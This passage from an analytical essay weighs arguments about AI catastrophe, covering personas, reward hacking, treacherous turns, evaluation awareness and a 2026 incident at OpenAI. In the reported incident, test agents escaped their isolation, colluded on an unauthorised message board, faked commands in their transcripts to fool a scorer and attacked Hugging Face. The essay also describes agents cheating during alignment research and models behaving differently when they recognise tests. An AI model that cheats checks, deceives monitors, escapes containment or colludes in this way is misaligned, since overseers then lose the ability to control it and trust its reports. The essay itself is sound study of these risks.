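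The numbers are invented, and real training needs far more than two examples. Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't quite support a strict version of this account, in which training only updates the model's expectations in this way. But the account shows why the request can matter as much as the answer, which they illustrate by comparing praising a child for bullying with praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. Developers can use this by rewriting the training request so that it permits the unwanted behaviour, a method called *inoculation prompting*.

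Lu and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues describe, looked for the assistant's character inside models and found a direction in the models' internal activity, which they call the *Assistant Axis*. The assistant sits at one end, close to helpful human professionals. The same axis exists in the pre-trained versions, so post-training apparently selects a region that was already there. Some conversations, including emotional ones, can push a model away from that region, making its behaviour less like an assistant's.

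*Large language models can drift from helpful personas to harmful ones*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that when researchers limited this drift, harmful responses fell from 83% to 41% in Qwen3 32B and from 65% to 33% in Llama 3.3 70B, with no general loss of ability. Halving the rate is good evidence that a model's character matters. But the remaining rates are still rather high, which suggests that a firmly held character isn't enough to prevent harmful responses.

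There may also be something behind the character. At one extreme, the assistant is a mask worn by an alien creature with its own aims. AI researchers often draw this creature as a *shoggoth*, one of H. P. Lovecraft's monsters. At the other extreme, the model is more like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. Marks and colleagues aren't sure which view is closer to the truth.

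In one experiment, a user writes that they are about to toss a coin. If it lands heads, the assistant must work out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and if tails, it must write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the result, and the model continues it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, including some that swapped which side led to which task, it consistently favoured the more pleasant task, while its pre-trained version usually gave each side about 50%.

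Post-training had therefore changed what the model wrote even in the user's part of the conversation. The preference was a decent one in this case, but developers trying to predict a model's behavior can't assume that its preferences show up only in the assistant's lines.

Hubinger put the chance that training would select a catastrophically misaligned persona at 10–15%. He thinks the misaligned personas seen so far are easy to detect, because they write their bad intentions into their visible reasoning and people can catch them with made-up scenarios. He expects later ones to be harder to detect. A weak model can only imitate a superintelligence poorly, so training favours characters borrowed from fiction. A stronger model could score better by acting on its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave, and if that guess were misaligned, the model might also be good at hiding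 the misalignment.

Early signs suggest that tests will become less informative. Amodei says Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised during some pre-release evaluations that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal activity to make it behave as if nobody were evaluating it, the model became more misaligned.

The deepest disagreement is about whether a good character is evidence of good values. Hubinger is so impressed by Claude 3 Opus that, if he had to choose, he'd probably pick the values it would reach on ideal reflection over those a median human would reach. A commenter on LessWrong replied that Anthropic is at most a millionth of the way to getting humane values into Claude. Asked why, the commenter offered only the expectation that nothing in whatever plays the character would want what humans want once its options were unlimited, and recommended further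 reading, including Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The millionth isn't a measurement, but the objection is serious because a convincing performance and real concern for people could look the same in every conversation so far.

### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any personas. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human games to copy, so their play can't have come from a human character. For a language model, the question is how much of its later behaviour comes from this kind of training and how much from characters it had already learned.

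The experiments that Marks and colleagues cite give conflicting evidence on whether later training adds new abilities to a model. In one, language models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pre-training data, which suggests that later training mostly draws out existing abilities. In another, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain new ones. Developers greatly increased later training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, thinking in terms of personas didn't become less useful. They expect that it could become less useful as training grows further. A LessWrong reader of their post pointed to the *AI 2027* scenario, in which the effects of later training become significant as developers start to spend more computing power on reinforcement learning than on pre-training.

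The clearest observed failure at this stage comes from *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the automatic check. In November 2025 Anthropic published the study "Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL". As Amodei describes it, the researchers trained Claude in real production environments where cheating was possible, and told it not to cheat. Claude cheated anyway, then behaved as if it had concluded that it was a bad person and took up other destructive behaviours. Hubinger calls the misalignment egregious.

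In the insecure-code experiment, researchers supplied the bad examples themselves. In this one, they first told the model about ways to cheat, through specially made documents or prompts, but didn't train it on the other destructive behaviours. The loopholes were also in environments that Anthropic actually used. This partly answers the complaint that such experiments merely trap a model into misbehaving, though a model without the hints might have cheated less.

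The remedy was inoculation prompting, in which researchers changed the instruction to say, roughly, "please cheat whenever you can, because it will help us understand our training environments". According to Amodei, this solved the problem because cheating with permission no longer implied a bad character. The persona account predicts this result, which would be surprising if training simply strengthened whatever behaviour it rewards. But the remedy addressed the effects of the cheating and did not stop the cheating itself. *Conditional misalignment* also warns that common interventions against emergent misalignment can hide it, so a model may seem aligned until something in the context triggers the misalignment.

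Amodei thinks that developers can deal with any one trap once they know about it, but that there are probably a vast number of others.

Hubinger worries most about a failure that nobody has really seen yet, and gave it a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. His argument has four steps:

- There is a lot of money in AI that can pursue results in the world over long periods, such as an AI chief executive, and tasks like these reward gaining resources and power.
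- Enough training on them will produce a coherent agent with long-term goals, where lighter training would only have brought out an existing persona.
- Most agents of this kind would pretend to share their developers' aims, so that training leaves their own goals alone.
- Once an agent is pretending, training that rewards only results puts no pressure on its real goals, which can then drift anywhere.

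This is the strongest version of the claim that reinforcement learning selects for ruthlessness, because it is specific about which training would do it and how much. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation that already hints at this behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise profit while running a business, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. But it was instructed to seek profit, and dishonest merchants are common in human writing, so a persona could explain this as well as a new kind of agent could.

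The second and third steps have drawn most of the criticism. A reply on the Alignment Forum argues that reinforcement learning selects only slightly for such traits, and that it would take a great deal of selection to overcome a model's benign starting point. If a benign character begins with odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favour, and each round of training makes a ruthless one 1% more likely relative to it, the odds are even after about 700 rounds. If the advantage is 0.1%, that takes about 6,900 rounds, and if training slightly favours the benign character, the odds never become even. One reason training might favour the benign character, given by a LessWrong commenter, is that maintaining and hiding a secret goal uses computation that could go towards the task. That may be right for short tasks. On very long ones, the habit of planning for distant goals would help with the task too, so a secret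 goal might need little extra computation.

### One goal or a hundred

Yudkowsky says Amodei has misunderstood the pessimists. He says they imagine a superintelligence that wants only paperclips because one goal is easier to explain, and that the results would be the same if it wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this reply in *On The Adolescence of Technology* and calls Amodei's description of the pessimists a straw man.

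Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals doesn't matter much. If an AI values paperclips at 2 points each and staples at 3, it has a use for all the steel it can get, and adding 98 other steel products wouldn't change that. It matters more whether any of the hundred goals would hold the AI back. Suppose 99 of them level off, as Yudkowsky assumes, and are worth at most 1 point each, so that taking everything would gain the AI at most 99 points. If the hundredth goal, worth 200 points, is that people stay alive and in charge, the AI will leave them alone. But a single goal that never levels off, like the one in Adler's example, could outweigh any fixed amount of concern for people.

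So Amodei's evidence about personas is relevant, because decent people strongly object to killing others for their resources, and an AI that had really acquired a decent human character might object too. Amodei's own reason is that such minds are complicated, but complexity doesn't make a mind safe.

Mowshowitz thinks a complicated psychology is a way of coping with limitations, and he expects a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over it" and effectively act optimally, as people do when they get very good at something. He adds that an AI could want power without being a ruthless calculator, because someone trying to be virtuous could also conclude that having more power would be good.

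This seems plausible for methods. A surgeon with thirty years' experience makes fewer wasted movements than a student, and two excellent surgeons may operate in much the same way. But their skill doesn't determine why they became surgeons or whom they are willing to operate on. To show that a humanlike concern for others would disappear too, Mowshowitz would need to treat that concern as one of the limitations, and his analogy with experts doesn't support this. His point about virtue is harder to dismiss, because many people in history took power when they were sure they would use it well.

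### Do failures follow an aim?

If an AI's mistakes are scattered at random, they may cause accidents, but they won't add up to a plan. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is scatter. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so all its error is variance and its error-incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between 11 and 15 has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence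 is 4/(9 + 4), or about 31%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Longer attempts at the *same* question were also much less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the pattern wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer.

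The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate test, the researchers trained small models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

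Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. That counts against the idea that greater ability automatically turns a model into a single-minded agent. It also fits Amodei's remark about messiness, though he expects long-term coherence to increase as models take on longer tasks. His expectation and their conclusion can both be right, because error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. If squared bias falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, even though both sources of error have shrunk and the model is more reliable.

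Hägele and colleagues point out a more important limitation of their study. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. Where training rewards the wrong thing, as happens in reward hacking, they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would do the wrong thing more consistently. Developers can also reduce scatter. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers cut the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but averaging can't help once an email has been sent or a file deleted.

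### Repairing known faults

Optimists can accept that every stage of training produces faults if developers can find and fix them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI could fix such faults. They chose ten, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking, and assigned teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to each. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

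The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. A method that raised a model's result from 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect, achieved 0.3 out of a possible 0.4, or 75%. Agents had to do well on three to five tests at once, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that achieved 90%, 90% and 0% scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

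For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and improved behaviour in almost all simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault. Training against only one test didn't generalise this way. In an early trial on a much larger system, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to bring an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released version's scores on the same ten faults.

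Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which there was one, taking 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost far less, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person.

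This is good evidence for optimism about faults that people already know how to measure. But some of the agents cheated, even though their job was to make other AI systems behave well. Chen and colleagues excluded about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) because monitoring caught cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, some built training data to imitate the tests, and some hid a step that broke the rules.

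*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which automated research produces convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor AIs notice. Developers would then be confident that they had aligned a system when they hadn't. This is less likely when a benchmark settles whether a repair works, which is one reason Chen and colleagues chose the faults they did. Hubinger would probably agree with them about those faults, since he expects developers to succeed if they only have to train away problems that are easy to detect. He compares that task to building a steam engine, but fears that alignment will turn out to be more like the Apollo programme. He doesn't think present models provide much evidence either way.

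### Do pessimists neglect training?

Hubinger divided the danger by the type of training that would cause it, gave each part a probability in advance, and lowered one of those probabilities when the evidence went against it. The charge therefore does not apply to him.

Yudkowsky and Soares also take training into account. Their description of AI as grown rather than crafted is a claim about training, and so is their explanation of why an AI would have aims nobody intended. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Soares describes a "sharp left turn", a point at which a system's abilities start to generalise very widely while its alignment doesn't. *Wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem*, by another pessimist, starts from the procedure that searches for a network's weights and argues that this search will soon lead towards powerful agents.

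But arguments like these use only one fact about training, that it selects for performance. This is as true of a chess program that has never seen a human game as of a model that has read most of what humans have written. These pessimists need to explain why they think that difference won't matter in the end, because the experiments on personas suggest that it matters now. So the charge is partly right, because they discuss training but make little use of the differences between its stages.

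The same criticism applies to optimists. Someone who compares an AI to a robot vacuum cleaner has paid less attention to training than any of these pessimists. Someone whose optimism rests on personas has to explain what happens when reinforcement learning becomes the larger part of training.

Hubinger's estimates for the separate dangers can be combined into a rough overall risk. Suppose the three dangers are independent, and his 2024 estimates for personas and long tasks still hold, along with his lower one for pre-training. The chance that at least one of them proves catastrophic is then between 1 − 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.80 and 1 − 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.75, or roughly 29% to 39%. The true figure would be lower if the dangers overlap, and higher if he has left something out. This range is far from both zero and one, and it rests on the degrees of belief of one researcher, though one who knows the training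 process from the inside.

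## Whether early systems are evidence about later ones

Developers can experiment only on AI systems that already exist. Their findings help with superintelligence only if they carry over from one generation of systems to the next, and Goertzel's 2010 research programme depends heavily on this happening.

He proposed the programme because he doubted that researchers could prove a design safe before building it. In the IEET essay, he objects that such a proof would depend on today's physics, which physicists may revise, and on an exact definition of friendliness, which nobody has. He also suspects that any highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing will be somewhat unpredictable. He therefore wanted researchers to study early systems and develop a theory from them before humanity decided whether to continue. Bostrom expected less from this kind of work. In a passage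 Goertzel quotes, he says that experience will probably play a large part in building AI, but that trial and error seems to have only a limited role in learning to control it.

Goertzel's programme needs three things to be true:

- Progress is gradual enough for people to study one generation before a much more dangerous one arrives.
- The behaviour of early systems is representative of how later ones will behave.
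- People will stop if the findings are bad.

Goertzel himself comes close to denying the last of these, since he writes in the same essay that the human race won't voluntarily halt technological progress. The unpredictability he expects is also hard to reconcile with the claim that early systems are representative of later ones.

### Time to learn

Bostrom described a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days. People would have almost no chance to deliberate, and their fate would depend on preparations they had already made. Goertzel fairly objects that this passage assumes the resulting AI would be bad for us. Even if the AI weren't bad for us, though, nobody would have time to study it and develop a theory. Anyone who expects a takeoff like this will also think it dangerous to build the early systems, because one of them might take off.

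In 2010 Goertzel argued that a hard takeoff is very unlikely until some system has very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and that progress to that point will be somewhat gradual. That would give people a warning, though perhaps a short one. By 2015 he expected the gap between a human-level machine and a world-transforming event to be significantly less than 16 years. A few years is plenty of time for experiments, but rather short for developing a science of machine ethics and then having all of humanity decide together.

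Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (2024) argues against a sudden jump because AI had already begun to improve AI without any dramatic turning point. It counts more than 30 places where Meta used its Llama models to filter or generate training data for Llama 3.1. Yet Meta's workforce on the project also grew, from about 170 credited people for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1. The article predicted that coding agents would write 80 to 95% of the code for new models within a few years, still without a clear moment when they took over the job.

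A reader replied that self-improvement becomes a dominant force only once AI has removed the last few human bottlenecks. Suppose AI does part of the research a hundred times faster, while people do the rest at the old pace. If AI does 80% of the work, research takes 0.2 + 0.8/100 of the original time, so it goes about 4.8 times faster. At 95% it goes about 17 times faster, and at 100% it goes a hundred times faster. Automating the last 5% multiplies the speed by almost six. Progress could look gradual for years and then become very fast, without AI getting any better at the tasks it already does.

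The current evidence fits both accounts. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made these ratings. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) found that a bottleneck remains. AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. AI is doing more of the research, but this hasn't yet produced anything like a takeoff. Overall capability, as Epoch AI measures it, has risen at a steady pace since late 2024.

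Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only a threshold beyond which the old safety methods fail, not a takeoff within days. Kraus guesses that they have in mind something like the way human intelligence shot past that of chimpanzees after our brains grew several times larger. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on earlier tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. If they're right, gradual progress gives researchers more time to study systems, but only systems that haven't crossed the threshold.

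### The treacherous turn

Bostrom also gave the best-known reason to doubt that early behaviour is representative. In a *treacherous turn*, an AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak, and increasingly so as it gets smarter, so people watching it would see its record improve from year to year. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and begins to reshape the world according to its real aims.

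Goertzel accepts that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn, but sees no reason to think one especially likely. He suggests looking for such turns in AIs below human level. Researchers could find out under what conditions an agent turns on its makers, and whether the quality of its relationship with them matters.

This is a sensible proposal, but seeing weak systems act against their developers would be more informative than not seeing it. If they did, that would be strong evidence that the problem is real, and researchers could study the cause. If they didn't, they might have no hostile aims, or they might not yet be clever enough to hide any. The insecure-code model with a hidden trigger could also pass ordinary tests, though it was only responding to a cue its trainers had planted.

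An AI can get a treacherous turn past a tester only if it can tell when it is being tested. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, measured this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking instructions or withholding information. Covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert action less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes the situation is real. Amodei gives similar evidence, reporting that a test model behaved worse when researchers suppressed its sense of being evaluated.

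Good test results are weaker evidence of safety when a system can recognise some of the tests, but they are still evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is a schemer, that an honest system never fails a test, and that a schemer misbehaves in 20% of the tests it doesn't recognise. A schemer that recognises no tests has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of passing ten in a row, so ten passes lower the probability that the system is a schemer from 10% to about 1.2%. If a schemer recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in all of those, it fails only 1% of tests overall. Ten passes then lower the probability only to about 9.1%, and reaching 1.2% would take about 222 passes. If a schemer recognises every test, passes don't lower the probability at all.

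### A chain reaction that died out

*Don't Worry – It Can't Happen*, by the catastrophic-risk researcher Anders Sandberg, discusses an old example of people extrapolating too far from a safe result. In 1940, a *Scientific American* article with the same title told readers that they needn't fear nuclear chain reactions. It described a French experiment on a large mass of uranium under water. Splitting atoms released neutrons, which split a few more atoms, but the neutrons were too fast to react much and the process died out. The experimenters warned that this result might hold only under their conditions, but according to the article, most scientists thought it very likely held in general.

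The experiment was sound, but engineers could change the conditions. Slowing the neutrons down with a suitable material makes a reactor possible, and using a material that fast neutrons split easily makes a bomb possible. Sandberg says the reassurance would have been justified if the conditions couldn't change, if the result extended smoothly beyond them, or if the thing that was impossible was relevant to the risk. He joins these with "or", but relevance seems necessary in every case. For instance, even if AI systems will never stop making things up, that doesn't make them safe, since people also make things up and can be dangerous.

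A smooth trend can also lead to an abrupt change. Suppose each neutron in a chain reaction produces 0.9 new ones on average. After 50 rounds, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about five. If each produces 1.1 instead, the thousand grow to about 117,000. An experimenter who had tried only 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would have seen the reaction die out every time. Measuring how many new neutrons each one produced would have given a much better warning than recording whether anything had exploded.

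Sandberg sees the same mistake in claims that AI isn't reliable enough to improve itself or do anything nefarious well. Developers are trying hard to make it more reliable, so that can change. We therefore shouldn't infer that superintelligence will be safe just because current models haven't killed anyone. But Sandberg's conditions for extrapolating apply to alarming results as well. A model's misbehavior after researchers train it on insecure code is evidence about superintelligence only if its cause will still be present, or if the effect extends smoothly to more capable systems.

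### The dispute over empiricism

Yudkowsky attacks the same kind of reassurance in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), a dialogue about a fraudulent investment fund. Everyone who has withdrawn money from the fund got back 144% of their investment after two years, so a spokesperson tells the audience to trust the data and ignore elaborate theories about the owner's motives. An epistemologist answers that the data fit two theories: the owner may be investing well, or he may be paying early investors with later investors' money. Either way, predicting future payments from past ones requires a theory about what produced them, and the owner's honesty is no more directly observable than his scheming would be.

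The dialogue then applies this to AI in five stages, which its characters call an oversimplification:

1. AIs seem compliant, but probably have little behind their surface behaviour.
2. They talk openly about foolish plans to wipe people out, and companies train them not to.
3. They have more coherent goals, but training can still remove the ones they reveal.
4. They know what their makers want to see and show it to them.
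5. They calculate that they would win, and act.

Good behaviour in the first stage would show little about the fifth, and in the fourth stage it would show almost nothing.

Yudkowsky also sets two conditions for relying on a simple comparison with past cases. There should be only one defensible *reference class*, the set of past cases used for comparison, and the new case should be as similar to those cases as they are to each other. This year's holiday shopping meets both conditions, but superintelligence doesn't, because one could compare it with earlier AI models, earlier inventions, or the arrival of a more intelligent species.

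A reviewer of the essay couldn't find anyone who made the spokesperson's argument in 2024, and doubted that it was at all common. That's a fair criticism of which argument the essay chose to rebut, since more careful optimists don't claim that a lack of past disasters proves later systems will be safe.

A better reply for empiricists is that arguments made without data are no more trustworthy. David Hume held that people learn what causes what only from experience; and nobody has experience of superintelligence. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that even the near-future behavior of AI systems is very difficult to predict, and that predicting the safety of later systems from first principles seems harder still. The fund is also easier to judge than AI. The epistemologist is suspicious partly because experience has shown that reliable 20% annual returns are very hard to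 achieve, and people have seen many frauds of this type. The theory used to predict later AI systems from earlier ones has been tested much less.

Yudkowsky is right that everyone needs a theory, including people who think they are just reporting the data. But that doesn't make his own theory right by default. Good behaviour can't support a theory that predicts it from both harmless and cunning systems. Pessimists would need some other observation that is more likely under their theory than under its rivals, and one candidate dates from the summer of 2026.

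### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in July 2026, models being tested with reduced safeguards in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. The models then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited outside investigators, who spent six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents were doing.

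The evaluation asked each agent to exploit a specific software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and, in the process, noticed that other agents were running in parallel. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other shared an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

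Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. So they organised research projects to deceive the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never implemented the check. If so, simply submitting the string would have worked, and hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face because of a mistaken belief about how they would be scored.

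Some agents also learned to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such fakes, all of them small.

The investigation mostly covers one week. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

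*OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, describes an earlier failure in which an OpenAI model, trained to keep working without giving up, tried to escape its test environment when it reached the limits. The post comments that "everything is going as predicted". That is broadly fair, since pessimists had said for years that a system bent on a task would treat restrictions as obstacles and conceal what it was doing. Some of their critics had disagreed. In 2024 Understanding AI imagined a science chatbot that suggested hacking someone else's data centre to finish an experiment sooner, and said there would be no reason to give it the power to do so. The agents were able to attack Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI deciding to let them, because they found a way out of an environment that was supposed to contain them.

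The details, however, surprised even Ajeya Cotra, a specialist and one of the investigators, whose forecasts came up earlier. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* lists five things she had got wrong beforehand. She hadn't expected so many agents, so much illicit messaging, or such efforts to manipulate the logs. She had thought the models wanted to steal the answer key, and Fortune (2026) likewise reported in July that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. She was also surprised that agents altruistically volunteered for experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, so that the group could learn something. A theory in which each agent cares only about its own score doesn't predict this behavior.

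Kraus suggests that if one AI agent attempted a takeover, others might resist. In July many agents colluded instead, but this is a weak test of what rival systems would do because the agents came from one company and had similar tasks. At least one agent called another's activity malicious and refused to participate, according to a passage that a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion of the investigators' report.

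The incident is evidence against assuming that early systems are representative. Cotra says that the typical publicly documented cheat six months earlier was a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. The model that drove the attack wasn't unusually large. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol model and trained for persistence and for collaboration among agents. This resembles Sandberg's example because developers had deliberately changed the conditions in which earlier models seemed manageable. OpenAI, quoted in Reece (2026), says that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they put in more reasoning effort.

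Cotra thinks this incident "feels like" more than half the way from those earlier cheats to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six months frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden, unauthorised operation running inside an AI company. That operation might then recruit later models and gradually gain control of the company. Cotra read the evidence closely and her warning is serious, but nobody knows how to measure the distance to a takeover. She also assumes that another jump of the same kind will follow. A reader of her post asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines with no internet connection, which would have been much easier than solving alignment.

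People did learn from the failure, which is encouraging for Goertzel's programme. The investigators could read the agents' reasoning, and what they found corrected the early account of motives. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller success. During limited internal use of a long-running model, the company saw new kinds of failure, paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored some access. Its existing tests had missed these failures, and OpenAI says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

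But researchers need to know what caused the failure before they can apply its lesson to the next generation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to find out whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs or appears suddenly. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* partly answers this by reporting that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Developers can stop rewarding that, but the behaviour would be much harder to fix if it came from persistence in general, because persistence is a large part of what makes these agents useful.

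Cotra also worries that later warnings may be less clear. The July agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and could have hidden more from people if they had tried. A later generation might try, which would make its record look better than the July agents' record.

### Stopping when the news is bad

OpenAI had warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web reports that an internal team saw models reach the open internet from their test environment in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. According to the timeline in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, OpenAI halted its cybersecurity evaluations on 19 July, about six days after the attack ended. The company now calls the incident a "warning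 shot" for itself and the world.

OpenAI did later pause some of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it went further and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

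These decisions are evidence against the view that developers will never stop. Shelving a release because of internal tests is close to what Goertzel's programme requires. But the two training pauses came only after failures, and the company decides when to resume. Goertzel wanted humanity to make that decision collectively, guided by a theory.

Anthropic moved in the other direction in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company in a close race may reason, perhaps correctly, that pausing would only let a less careful competitor get ahead. But this means that bad findings are least likely to make a company pause when the race is closest.

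Suppose five developers could each build a dangerous next generation, and each has an 80% chance of stopping after bad news. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stop is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Governments could raise that chance by making the developers stop together, but Goertzel was sceptical of regulation too. In 2015 he thought AI would be harder to regulate than nuclear weapons, which need specialised materials and expensive machinery and have no obvious commercial use.

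## Whether unpredictability supports optimism

Goertzel hoped that people would learn enough from early systems to decide together whether to continue. Cowen doubts that anyone can learn enough about such a radical technology, and he would continue anyway. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he cites fire as well as printing, which helped bring about the scientific revolution and perhaps the Wars of Religion. He argues that people were right to adopt both even though they couldn't foresee the final effects of either. He thinks we can predict the effects of such technologies imperfectly over the short term, and not much further.

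Cowen also argues that intelligent people talk themselves into expecting disaster because destroying things is easier than creating them, which makes a catastrophe easy to describe. A good future depends on many things fitting together in ways nobody can spell out in advance. He says that the longer people argue about the future from a blank slate, the gloomier they get, and the more they suffer from an "illusion of predictability". He therefore refuses to debate the pessimists' scenarios one by one. He considers every specific scenario unlikely, and extinction a distant possibility like all the others.

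He expects someone to ask whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land, and he answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. For most of their lives, Americans have enjoyed world dominance and an absence of radical technological change, and he expects this period to end whatever anyone decides about AI. If people must face radical uncertainty anyway, they might as well get something in return, such as cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks and a longer spell of American leadership. (He does support work on alignment, and has funded some of it.)

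### Alexander's starship

Alexander normally restates an opponent's argument in its strongest form before attacking it. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he admits he can't work out the strongest form of Cowen's argument, so he tries three. His test case is a hundred-mile-long alien starship that astronomers have spotted approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was about to happen, but that radical uncertainty would not be a reason to relax.

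Cowen may mean that things very rarely kill humanity, so we should keep the probability low until someone produces strong evidence. But the first starship has no base rate of its own, and neither does AI, so we have to borrow one from some reference class. An optimist can count about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone, and arrive at roughly 0%. Alexander counts about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent species replaced a less intelligent one, as *Homo erectus* replaced *Homo habilis*. He says the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time, which gives roughly 100%.

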